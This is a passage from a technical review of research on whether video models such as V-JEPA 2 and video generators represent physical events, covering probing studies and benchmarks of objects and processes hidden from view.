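| Continuity | 26 / 47 | 32 / 51 | 28 / 47 |

The explicit record made a large difference when the event was hidden but little when it was visible, as a memory for objects should. This system's total error for object permanence was 12%, compared with 27% for ADEPT. But its performance on hidden violations of continuity remained close to chance, so a model with permanence built in can still fail to detect when an object jumps from one place to another behind a screen.

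Riochet and colleagues also trained the system's parts on the true positions and outlines of objects in 15,000 simulated videos, information that V-JEPA never gets. The system's success shows what an explicit record of objects can do, but not whether a network could develop one from unlabelled video.

In newer designs, researchers try to add memory without specifying objects. Yuan and colleagues attached a module called HERA to a frozen V-JEPA 2. HERA sorts features from earlier in the clip into early, middle and recent groups and adds an overall summary. It then uses a small set of trainable vectors to retrieve information that seems relevant and pass it to the predictor. The researchers trained HERA on 14,000 simulated videos from another physics dataset, using the same kind of loss as V-JEPA.

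HERA gained only nine pairs out of 506 on IntPhys 2, but Yuan and colleagues emphasise larger percentage gains on some subsets. With a fixed camera, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 57.7% on continuity and from 46.2% to 63.5% on immutability. These percentages fit subsets of 52 pairs, which would make the gains six and nine pairs. The researchers also selected the best context length separately for each subset, so the gains may partly reflect that choice. Simpler memories that stored earlier features without the same retrieval step gained one or two pairs on the full set. Storing more of the past evidently isn't enough, but the differences are too small to show which retrieval method works best.

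Nobody has yet run the belief probe on a model with built-in memory. Xie and Alanwar say this is the first test they would add, because it would show what result the probe gives when a model does keep track of a hidden object.

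## Physical information inside the networks

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity instead of its output. They can locate the physical information in a frozen encoder and describe its form. In February 2026, Joseph and colleagues published a detailed study of this kind on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2.

### A jump a third of the way through

A transformer processes its tokens in a series of layers, each of which adds something to the vectors from the layer before. The ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers and represents each tubelet with 1,024 numbers. After every layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tubelets in a clip and trained a linear probe on the average to sort IntPhys videos into possible and impossible. A linear probe computes

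score = w · h + b

where h is the averaged vector and training sets w and b. The sign of the score gives the label. Because the probe can only weight and add the numbers, high accuracy means that the network has already put the information into a simple form.

Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, then rose sharply to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network. This rise occurred in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and for all three IntPhys properties. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

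Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone, though the name may be too specific. A probe for detecting shuffled frames also showed the jump, while probes for recognising photographs, counting objects and classifying Something-Something clips did not. The change seems to concern how frames fit together over time, which includes physical plausibility.

Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, which V-JEPA 2's predictor receives. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on each layer's features and repeated the IntPhys surprise test, and the middle layers gave the best results. But a predictor trained on the first layer also did well, although a probe can recover almost nothing from that layer. They suggest that the predictor computed the missing information itself. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the network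 can't obtain the information.

### Speed, direction and plausibility

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling at a constant velocity, in eight directions and at seven speeds, to find out which aspects of motion appear at the jump. Speed was readable from the first layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the jump. Information about direction was scattered over the picture in fragments tied to particular places until the jump, after which many individual patches contained enough to identify the direction.

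A probe that combines all the patches can make some use of the fragments, so the layer at which direction is first detected depends on the probe. This may explain why the probes in *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, distinguished eight directions with 96% accuracy by layer 4 of the same network, well before the jump at around layer 8.

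Direction and plausibility become readable at about the same depth, so the network might use one to compute the other. Joseph and colleagues looked for axes that the two variables share. A linear probe's weights define an axis in the 1,024-dimensional feature space, and training further probes at right angles to the earlier ones gives a set of axes for each variable. At layer 8, direction had 136 axes and plausibility 15, with an average angle of 69 degrees between the two sets. The direction axes captured 12.9% of the plausibility axes, no more than the 13.3% (136/1,024) expected by chance from 136 random axes.

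Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't reuse direction when it represents plausibility, but I don't think the angles establish this. A program that judged plausibility by comparing an object's motion with a forecast would use the motion but store the result separately. A ball is also equally plausible rolling left or right, so a good plausibility probe should ignore direction.

Joseph and colleagues' experiment with attention is more informative. Attention lets a tubelet's vector take in information from other tubelets. They blocked attention to nearby tubelets, only in the layers around the jump, then tested three kinds of probe. For direction, the table gives R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. A time step is one tubelet, or two frames.

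| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking the connections barely impaired photograph recognition, so they mattered mainly for information that depends on time. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that direction and plausibility rely on the same local processing.

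The table also shows the two coming apart. The combined block nearly eliminated direction but left plausibility at 61.7%, about the same as when direction was still at 0.93. Blocking three time steps had the opposite effect, reducing plausibility to guessing while direction remained fairly readable. This supports the claim of separate representations better than the angles do. (Blocking three time steps is hardly "local", though. The clip has only eight, so a tubelet near the middle can then draw on just one of them. Blocking a single step lowered IntPhys accuracy only to 76.4%.)

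### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Suppose a feature vector has two entries, one for a ball's colour and one for its direction, and the next layer multiplies the direction entry by zero. A probe could read the direction perfectly, yet changing it would have no effect on the output. V-JEPA 2 may similarly leave information about the ball in the closed box unused, since the ball can be read from the encoder's features but seldom appears in the prediction.

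To test whether a network uses physical information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and measure what happens. They can remove it (ablation) or replace it with something else (steering).

Joseph and colleagues took clips of balls moving in all eight directions and altered the features at layer 8 so that their probes would read the direction as 90 degrees every time. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. When they used the axes of 20 probes, the average distance between its readings and the target fell from 82.9 degrees to 11.9. With the axes of only one to five probes, it stayed above 50 degrees. In language models, by contrast, a single axis is often enough to change a behaviour such as refusing a request.

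This tested whether the steering generalised to a new probe. It didn't use V-JEPA 2's predictor, so the result doesn't show whether the predictor would have forecast a ball on a new course.

In the ICML paper on causal state variables, ablating the axes identified for direction at layer 7 had 43 times as much effect as ablating random axes. The ratio was 54 in the larger ViT-H encoder and 5.3 on real videos from Kinetics. The paper concludes that V-JEPA models encode motion as a causally functional variable. These interventions were also made in the frozen encoder, so they are evidence that direction matters to the encoder's own processing, but whether the predictor uses it remains open.

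### Five predictions of a physics engine

The table sets Joseph and colleagues' five predictions for a physics engine beside what they found.

| Expected of a physics engine | Found in the encoders |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is computed from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| Motion has horizontal and vertical components | Speed and direction separate more clearly |
| Different tasks share the same motion variables | Direction and plausibility have almost unrelated axes |
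| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens |
| Each object's motion is stored in particular patches | Direction is readable from patches across the picture |

The result on acceleration has a problem. In the clips used to test it, every ball started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate a, so its speed after t seconds was

v = at

All the clips had the same length, so a ball's average speed was exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore predict acceleration perfectly from average speed. We would expect the two to become readable together whether or not the network computes one from the other.

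The second result is compatible with a physics engine, and the evidence against shared variables comes mainly from the attention experiment.

The prediction of compactness fails most clearly. A physics engine needs two numbers for motion in a plane, whereas Joseph and colleagues could train 40 to 50 independent probes for direction around the jump, and up to 80 near the output. The ICML paper reports a direction subspace covering 57% of the encoder's dimensions. Its description of direction as a "state variable" is compatible with Joseph and colleagues' conclusion, because a variable can be spread across many dimensions and still have an effect.

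A network can spread a variable out and still represent it. The accuracy of Joseph and colleagues' successive direction probes rose and fell in a regular pattern, as if the network had stored the sine and cosine of the angle many times over. Many individual units also responded most strongly to one direction, and together they covered the full circle. Neuroscientists have found similar codes in brain areas that process motion.

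The test for object slots used a single ball on an empty floor, where a network has little need to represent objects separately. The results are good evidence that the encoder isn't organised like the memory of a video game, but weaker evidence that it relies on heuristics, the explanation favoured in the first version of the paper. At ICML, Joseph and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the representations are distributed and hierarchically organised.

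### Video generators that recognise more than they produce

Joseph and colleagues studied only encoders with masked training. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* examined three video diffusion models, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. These models normally start from noise, so there is no record of the internal states that would have produced a given real video. The researchers approximated those states by running the generation process backwards, from the real video to noise in 100 small steps, and trained linear probes on them.

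A separate network compresses the video before it reaches the diffusion model. Probes on the compressed video predicted whether an event was possible no better than chance, but probes inside the diffusion model did much better. Wan averaged 81.3% on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder. The diffusion model must therefore have combined information from different parts of the clip, although it was trained only to remove noise.

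The lead over V-JEPA 2 is less certain because each figure averages over all of a network's layers. An encoder that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 82% in the rest would average about 71%. Since V-JEPA 2's early layers are close to chance, the average understates how well its best layers score.

The researchers also added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used the plausibility probes to score the resulting videos. In Wan, plausibility was most readable around layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in layers 3 to 5. Some of this difference is expected because early noise passes through every later layer, but that doesn't explain why LTX-Video was sensitive in both its early and late layers.

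According to the paper's subtitle, these models "know more than they show". Its experiments support the claim about what the models know, since the launch speed of a simulated ball could also be recovered from their internal states (R² of 0.88 to 0.99 or more). The evidence that generators produce impossible events comes from other studies. The two tasks also differ, because a model probed on a finished video already has the ending in its input and only has to register whether it fits, while a model generating the video has to produce the ending.

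Steering a video generator can show whether it uses its physical information, because the effect is visible in the video it produces. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) steered Open-Sora and larger versions of Wan and CogVideoX. They first trained probes on simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls. Gravity was a good test because no single frame reveals it. A probe given one time slice of the compressed video recovered almost nothing about gravity (R² of 0.07 to 0.12), but a probe given the networks' activations for the same slice recovered much more (0.41 to 0.81).

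The information was concentrated at the object. Averaging the 1 to 2% of tokens around the ball gave better results than averaging all of them, while averaging an equally large area elsewhere in the picture gave worse results. This is closer to the object slots of a physics engine than what Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2, although the probe needed the ball's position from the simulator.

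In runs where the generated ball rolled left, Kneifl and colleagues then pushed the activations towards "right" during the early, noisy steps. In all three models, this made some of the balls roll right. It worked more often than a text prompt asking for a ball rolling right, which succeeded in 30% of runs with Wan and in 4% or fewer with the other two. Pushing towards "left" made none of them roll right. The generators therefore use the information about direction in their activations.

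The same method didn't work for other quantities, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the models use what they encode about gravity. Kneifl and colleagues also point out that their probes measure which physical states a model represents, not whether it applies the laws that connect them. A generator could correctly represent a ball's speed before and after a bounce without any rule relating the two speeds.

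Video generators do not use all the physical information that can be read from their internal features. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) trained a small verifier to predict physical plausibility from these features, then used it to abandon weak candidates partway through generation. With CogVideoX-2B, this worked as well as choosing the best of four finished videos and took 37% less time. The features of the abandoned candidates already contained signs of problems that the generator might not have corrected on its own.

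### Does the kind of training matter?

Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the diffusion model LTX-Video using the same probes. They used IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which pairs similar-looking videos that have the same question but opposite answers. They converted the MVP questions into plausibility judgements. They scored IntPhys 2 by scene, with four videos in each, and counted an MVP pair as correct only if both answers were right.

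The table compares a linear probe with an attentive probe, which receives all the tokens separately and can relate them to one another. Scores are averages over three training runs, using the best layer for each probe.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | MVP, linear (%) | MVP, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
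| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

No type of training gives the best results on every benchmark and probe. VideoMAE has the lowest score on IntPhys 2 with linear probes and the highest with attentive probes. LTX-Video, a diffusion model, has the best linear score on MVP but the lowest attentive scores on both MVP and IntPhys 2. Those attentive scores conflict with *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, in which diffusion models lead.

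The IntPhys 2 figures are also unstable because the probes' test set has only 51 scenes. VideoMAE leads V-JEPA 2 by four scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. In the first version of the paper, with one run per probe, V-JEPA 2.1 came first with 66.7% and VideoMAEv2 scored 15.7%, which is no better than guessing. At the time, Punzo and colleagues concluded that V-JEPA's training gave the best results, but they now say that the benchmark and the probe matter much more than any simple ranking of training methods.

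That first version also tested how much the scores depended on intact timing. On MVP, shuffling the frames lowered the scores of a small neural-network probe by 39 to 61%, and repeating a single frame lowered them by 86 to 100%. The probe needed information from several frames, and much of that information depended on their order.

The IntPhys 2 results were less consistent. V-JEPA's attentive probe scored 56.9% whether or not the frames were shuffled, but only 13.7% with a single repeated frame. Its score apparently depended on having several different frames, but not on their order. That is reasonable for some violations, because an object that changes shape shows both shapes in any order. But it means the probe can score well without following the object's path, which a model of physics would have to follow.

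### High scores on IntPhys and low scores on IntPhys 2

Linear probes that do well on IntPhys score much lower on IntPhys 2. Hristov and colleagues' probe on V-JEPA 2, for example, reached 57.9% on IntPhys 2. A shortage of examples can't be the main reason, since the main set of IntPhys 2 has nearly three times as many videos as the public IntPhys set.

A better explanation begins with what a linear probe needs. Take the IntPhys 2 scene in which a ball rolls towards an obstacle or along a clear path. Let c be 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there isn't, and let o be 1 if the ball changes course and −1 if it rolls straight on. The video is possible when c and o are equal. If the encoder represents the two facts separately, so that its features are the sum of a part for c and a part for o, the probe's score is

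score = αc + βo + b

where α and β are the weights it gives to each fact. The possible videos score α + β + b and −α − β + b, which average b. The impossible ones score α − β + b and −α + β + b, which also average b. No choice of weights can put both possible videos above both impossible ones. For the probe to succeed, the encoder must already have combined the two facts into a sign of whether they match.

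The original IntPhys balances its videos in a similar way, so balancing alone doesn't explain the difference. But it may explain why the early layers of V-JEPA 2 score 50% on IntPhys, since those layers combine little information from different parts of the video.

A mismatch also has to change the features in a similar way from scene to scene, or a probe trained on some scenes will fail on others. This is easier in IntPhys, which repeats a few violations with simple objects and screens, than in IntPhys 2, where the scenes vary much more. Hristov and colleagues found that in the later layers, the feature changes between a possible video and its impossible partner were not much better aligned across scenes than randomly matched ones. Changes of colour, by contrast, moved the features in a consistent direction. The features seem to have no common direction for "impossible" that a linear probe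 could learn.

Musa, Forghani and colleagues found in *What, Where, and How* (2026) that both V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encode camera motion. The camera moves in many IntPhys 2 scenes, so a plausibility probe has to be insensitive to this further source of variation.

This explanation fits Punzo and colleagues' results, in which linear probes ranked the four videos of a scene better than chance. Ranking within a scene cancels out much of the difference in appearance between scenes, as pairing does in the surprise test. Training a probe on IntPhys and applying it unchanged to IntPhys 2 would be a more direct check. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the high scores on IntPhys would reflect features specific to that benchmark's violations, not a general sign that something impossible has happened.

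## Video generators when a process is hidden from view

A hidden ball can simply stay where it is, but a glass that someone is filling behind a piece of cardboard should be fuller when the cardboard moves away. If water flows in at a steady rate Q and the glass has straight sides and a cross-section A, the level after t seconds out of sight is

h(t) = h₀ + Qt/A

where h₀ is the level when the glass was last visible. With a flow of 20 cubic centimetres per second and a cross-section of 30 square centimetres, three hidden seconds raise the water by 2 centimetres. A model with object permanence and nothing more would bring the glass back with the water still at h₀. V-JEPA 2 often loses even a stationary hidden ball, and Cosmos keeps one only if its box stays put, so there was little reason to expect video generators to do well on the harder case.

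### Cardboard, darkness and a turning camera

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, tested how video generators handle hidden processes using STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks. Each task gives the generator a starting picture and a prompt that starts a process and then interrupts the view. For ordinary generators, the prompt asks for an object such as a sheet of cardboard or a curtain to block the camera, or for the lights to go out, before the view clears. Models that accept camera movements have to turn away from the object and back. The processes include water being poured, butter melting in a pan, a wine glass falling off a table and a silkworm eating a leaf.

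Gemini 3.1 Pro, a multimodal language model, grades each video on five yes-or-no questions. The two set-up questions are whether the process started and whether the object was out of sight while the process was under way. The *progress* question is whether the process advanced in the right direction while the object was hidden, so any rise in the water level passes, whether it is half a centimetre or four. A video fails *physics* if it shows something impossible, such as the level falling while water pours in. It fails *coherence* if the scene is inconsistent, for example if a glass returns with a different shape. A video succeeds only if it passes all five questions.

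The first column of figures gives the share of videos in which the object really was out of sight.

| Model | Hidden (%) | Progress (%) | Physics (%) | Coherence (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
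| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 (camera) | 84.7 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunyuan-WorldPlay (camera) | 55.4 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World (camera) | 35.6 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C (camera) | 90.6 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

Every model succeeded less than 10% of the time, mostly because the process didn't progress. The physics and coherence scores are easy to misread because a frozen scene breaks no physical laws and stays perfectly coherent. Hunyuan-WorldPlay, for example, has the highest coherence score in the table but shows no progress.

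According to Ma and colleagues, the last four columns cover only videos that passed both set-up checks, but the figures don't fit. CogVideoX hid the object in 22.2% of its videos, so at most 50 of the 225 tasks could have passed both checks, and a single success in 50 would be 2%, not the reported 0.5%. Unless there were several videos per task, the percentages seem to be shares of all videos, including those in which the object was never hidden. This would make the open models look worse than they are. It matters less for Veo 3, which must have passed both checks in at least 69.6% of its videos, so its success rate among those can't be much above 12.5%.

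### The same process in full view

A generator may fail on an interrupted video because it can't draw the process at all, such as water filling a glass. To test this, Ma and colleagues reran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without the interruption. On average, the process progressed in 84.6% of full-view videos and 17.4% of interrupted ones, and the success rate was 46.2% in full view and 12.4% with an interruption. The two models' separate scores for interrupted videos average 15.3% for progress and 8.4% for success, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the drop is large either way. These generators can usually draw the process when it stays in view, although more than half of the full-view videos still contained some error.

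The interrupted videos failed in two main ways. In some, the process stopped. Veo 3 showed an air mattress with an open valve going flat in full view, but when the prompt included turning off the light, the mattress stopped deflating. In others, the scene became incoherent. A rectangular sponge grew wet and dark normally in full view, but when a sheet of cardboard passed in front of it, the sponge was round when it reappeared.

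The researchers' blog post, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, describes a case much like the glass of water. A cereal box blocks the view of a cup that is filling, and the cup is empty when it reappears. LingBot-World produced the same result when the camera turned away and back. This error is stranger than a stopped process, which would have left the water already in the cup. The generator may be reverting to the starting picture, which shows an empty cup.

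The comparison with full view is imperfect because the interrupted prompt contains more events: the cardboard has to arrive, stay and leave. A generator might omit the pouring because the prompt contains too many events, even if the cardboard never covered the glass. A control in which the cardboard enters beside the glass, without covering it, would separate this explanation from the effect of occlusion.

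The results for camera-controlled models are even harder to interpret as failures of memory, because these models tend to freeze the scene whenever the camera moves. When they do show a process, they often don't follow the camera instruction. LingBot-World kept the view fixed while food dye spread through water, and Genie 3 tilted up slightly to follow a rocket when it should have turned right. Camera motion and motion within the scene seem to interfere with each other, so a model could fail to fill the glass during a turn even if it still retained information about the glass.

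### How reliable the graders are

Three people labelled 180 of the videos. The automatic grader agreed with a person about progress 79.5% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. But progress is rare, so a grader that always answered "no" would also agree with people most of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore also report the average of the share of a person's "yes" answers that the grader matches and the share of "no" answers it matches. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. The grader scored 0.644, and people scored 0.623 against each other.

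The two measures together show roughly what kind of errors the grader makes. Suppose that people saw progress in 20% of the videos, and let s and n be the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that the grader matches. Then

0.2s + 0.8n = 0.795

(s + n)/2 = 0.644

and so s is about 0.39 and n about 0.90. The grader would miss six in ten of the processes that people thought had continued. It would also wrongly credit a tenth of the others, and these errors nearly cancel, so that it would report progress in 16% of videos instead of 20%. A verdict on any one glass of water is therefore weak evidence, while the average for a model may be about right. The equations also limit how far off the overall finding can be. If most videos showed no progress, as the benchmark reports, they have a solution only when people saw progress in fewer than about 29% of them.

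The coherence grader agreed with people better, at 0.864 on the second measure, but it may penalise correct videos. Its instructions count any change of state without a visible transition as incoherent, such as an intact ice cube that is suddenly fully melted. A process that continues correctly behind cardboard can look the same because the transition is hidden. This could lower the success scores, but not the progress scores.

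### Objects that return in the wrong state

Unlike *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has correct videos to compare generated ones with. In each of its 360 clips, the camera turns away from a changing object and later returns. The researchers filmed 164 of the clips, covering 30 processes such as pouring powder, and rendered the other 196 in Unreal Engine. Ten generators received the first frame and a prompt, and some also received the camera's path.

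The main measure, the Object Reappearance Score, is the share of frames after the return in which a detection program finds the object, multiplied by the program's average confidence. If the program finds the glass in six frames out of ten with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.48. Hunyuan-WorldPlay scored highest, at 0.582, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no current model reliably maintains an object while it is out of view.

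This score doesn't measure whether the object has changed as it should. A glass that reappeared with its old water level would score as well as a fuller one. Hunyuan-WorldPlay, the best model here, is also one of the two that made no progress on STEVO-Bench, so it seems a generator can be relatively good at bringing objects back without ever showing the changes that should have happened while they were hidden.

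Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each video, including some on whether an object's identity, path and state carried over. LTX-Video scored highest on these, at 57.0%, but its camera hardly moves, so objects rarely go out of view. Hunyuan-WorldPlay scored 55.6%. Half the questions in the initial set had "yes" as the correct answer, so a grader that always answered "yes" would give a score of about 50%.

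People agreed with the grader's answers 92.9% of the time, but the researchers measured this only on the correct videos, after removing the questions the grader got wrong on them. High agreement was therefore likely, and it is weak evidence of how well the grader handles generated videos, such as one with a half-melted glass.

If a generator keeps the object in view, the clip doesn't test its memory. *MBench* (2026), another memory benchmark, excludes such clips from its consistency scores and penalises them separately. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, also score whether a video carries out the test separately from whether it passes. They collected 9,600 videos from 23 generators, including newer ones such as Wan 2.6 and 2.7. In a typical task, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when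 the camera turns back. Only 2,073 videos, or about 22%, showed an object that left view and returned in a recognisable form.

For those videos, a language model answered questions about the object's position and state. The scores are the average probability it gave to the right answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Object returned (%) | State while visible | State after return |
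|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 73.0 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| LiveWorld | 39.6 | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | 33.2 | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 18.2 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1 (1.3 billion) | 13.8 | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Wan 2.6 | 12.7 | 0.682 | 0.556 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that video generators show an object returning to view in the same state as when it disappeared. They compared events in which an object moves to a new place with events in which it changes while staying in the same place, for example by folding or tipping over. Adding a move raised the score for state after return by 0.038, and adding a change in place lowered it by 0.068. GEN3C, which works from a stored 3D record of the scene, scored 0.711 for moves and 0.559 for changes in place. The record holds the positions of surfaces but nothing that happened after it was made. Water rising in a glass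 is a change in place, so it belongs to the harder kind.

The table is weaker evidence that hiding the object causes the errors. GEN3C's state score is higher after the object returns than while it is visible, as is true of 14 of the 23 models. The two scores can't be compared directly because they cover different videos, and requiring a recognisable return probably removes many of the worst ones. So the full-view comparison by Ma and colleagues remains the better evidence on this point, despite its longer prompts.

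Lu and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the score for Wan-Fun 2.1 fell from 0.657 to 0.621 when the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Since the two scores come from only about 70 and 90 returning videos, I wouldn't conclude from them that size hurts, though they also provide no evidence that it helps.

When people compared pairs of videos on the state after return, their grader chose the opposite video from the human judges in only 8 of 136 pairs. Ranking two videos is easier than checking one against the facts, though. *World Observer* (2026) objects that graders in these benchmarks judge whether a return looks natural, which doesn't establish where the object went while it was out of view. The glass has the same problem, because many water levels look natural and only one fits the flow. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?*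 (2026) instead uses a next instruction that exposes or uses the hidden state without naming it. For example, a prompt could have someone tip the glass over, and the amount spilled would show how full the generator had made it.

### How models process context, or what they trained on

Ma and colleagues believe the stopped processes expose a more basic problem than a lack of training videos in which something blocks the view of an event, though they accept that someone might argue for adding many such videos as a fix. They believe the problem lies in how video models process context. In many generators, attention lets every part of the clip draw on every other part, earlier or later. Ma and colleagues suggest that this kind of attention may poorly handle the frames that show only cardboard, which contain no information about the glass.

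The full-view results support part of this. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro can generate the process when it stays in view, so they don't simply lack examples of mattresses deflating or cups filling. They may still lack examples of those processes continuing behind something, and the experiment can't rule this out because nobody retrained the models. For camera-controlled models, Ma and colleagues suspect the training data. Much of the footage with complicated camera movements is rendered from static scenes, which could teach a model that the world stands still when the camera turns.

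*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. Its task is to predict the colours on the visible sides of a puzzle cube as it turns, which requires keeping track of the hidden sides. This was difficult for video generators, but much smaller networks, with about 2.8 million parameters, learned it accurately when given the colours as a short list instead of as video. The generators also improved substantially when the whole cube was visible every time it came to rest.

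This supports the claim that the difficulty lies in carrying a hidden state through video, since the rules of the cube were easy to learn. It counts against the narrower suspicion about attention, because the small networks succeeded both when they predicted in order and when they could use the whole sequence in both directions. Xie and Alanwar's results also count against it, since V-JEPA 2's predictor can use the clip in both directions and learned to predict the hidden ball after brief training on rendered boxes. But the ball didn't change inside the box, whereas predicting a glass that fills out of view requires a model to update the hidden state as well as remember it.

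Lu and colleagues blame the training objective, noting that no publicly documented loss for these models specifically rewards the right outcome of an unseen event. The ordinary loss does reward it to some extent. If a training clip shows someone walking in front of a glass as it fills, the network has to reproduce the higher liquid level afterwards. But the level affects only a few pixels, and a diffusion model can often detect it in the noisy frame it is cleaning up, without using the earlier frames. The model might therefore learn little about hidden processes from such clips, even if there were many.

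### Adding a memory

A memory of earlier frames should help generators if they fail because the cardboard frames push useful information out of reach, but it can also make things worse by bringing back an outdated scene, such as the half-full glass. Ma and colleagues tried VMem, a generator that stores earlier views and retrieves them when the camera returns. In one example, it reproduced the first frame almost exactly, including a ball that should have rolled down a slope in the meantime. They judged VMem only by eye because its videos contained severe visual errors during camera turns.

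HyDRA's developers trained its memory on synthetic videos of things leaving the view and coming back, so it comes closest to testing the missing-data explanation. Its score for state after return, 0.445, was the lowest of all 23 models. Lu and colleagues report that it tends to revert to the style of its synthetic training videos, so the low score may be due to that particular data. LiveWorld has a separate component that updates objects while they are out of view. It scored 0.600, below several models without such a component, and sometimes brought back a duplicate of the object. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing designs mostly store where things were and that generators need a memory for what has changed.

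*Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (November 2026) still describes the familiar failures, in which unobserved scenes freeze and objects vanish or look different on return. Its system, PanoEvo, generates a moving panorama of the full surroundings and then draws the camera's view from it, so a glass being filled keeps filling in the panorama while the camera points elsewhere. This should help when the camera turns away, but it doesn't obviously help when a cereal box hides the glass, because the box blocks the glass in the panorama too.

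*StateCraft* (2026) stores the state of the simulated world outside the video frames. A language model that can process images updates a graph of facts about that world, and the video model generates frames from the graph. Such a graph could record the water level even when something blocks the view of the glass. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the system on a simulated file explorer, where the hidden state consists of files and folders and changes only when the user acts. Water keeps rising without user input, so the graph would also need a rule for how fast it rises.

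## Video generators when the outcome is withheld

If a cup passes behind a cereal box while someone is filling it and is empty when it reappears, the generator may have lost track of the cup, or it may never have learned what pouring does. Ending the footage just before the outcome avoids the first problem because nothing goes out of sight, but the generator still has to predict what happens next and draw it.

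### Realistic videos with the wrong physics

Physics-IQ, the benchmark on which V-JEPA 2 helped to select better videos, was an early test of this kind. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator receives a single frame or up to three seconds of footage from each experiment and continues the video. Its score measures how closely the result matches the recording. The researchers filmed every experiment twice so that a score of 100 would mean a match as close as the one between two real takes.

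Of the eight models tested, VideoPoet had the highest physics score, 29.5, and Sora had the lowest, 10.0. Sora's videos were nevertheless the most realistic, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell them from real ones only 55.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Across all eight models, realism and physics had no significant correlation (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). A generator can clearly be realistic and physically wrong, but eight models are too few to show that the two qualities are unrelated. The correlation is negative only because of Sora, and by my calculation from the published scores, it is about +0.2 for the other seven models.

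Sora scored low partly because it often cut to another shot, which has little to do with physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) rewrote the prompts and removed irrelevant movement from the recordings. The rewritten prompts alone doubled the newer Sora 2's score on the original scale, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. Scores have risen since, and *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5% for its own model on the revised benchmark, the highest in its September 2026 comparison.

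A low score still doesn't identify what went wrong, or whether anything did. A generated ball matches the recording poorly if it never falls, falls late or falls along the wrong path, but also if it bounces in a different but possible direction.

### A ball that has just been let go

Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, tested for these failures separately. They filmed 62 falls of a ball, a red cube or a spinning top and made two clips from each, one ending when the object was let go and the other when it hit the surface. The generator received up to 0.55 seconds of video before the release or impact, and a prompt that described the event without giving the outcome. The researchers checked whether the consequence happened, when it started, and whether the motion obeyed the laws of falling.

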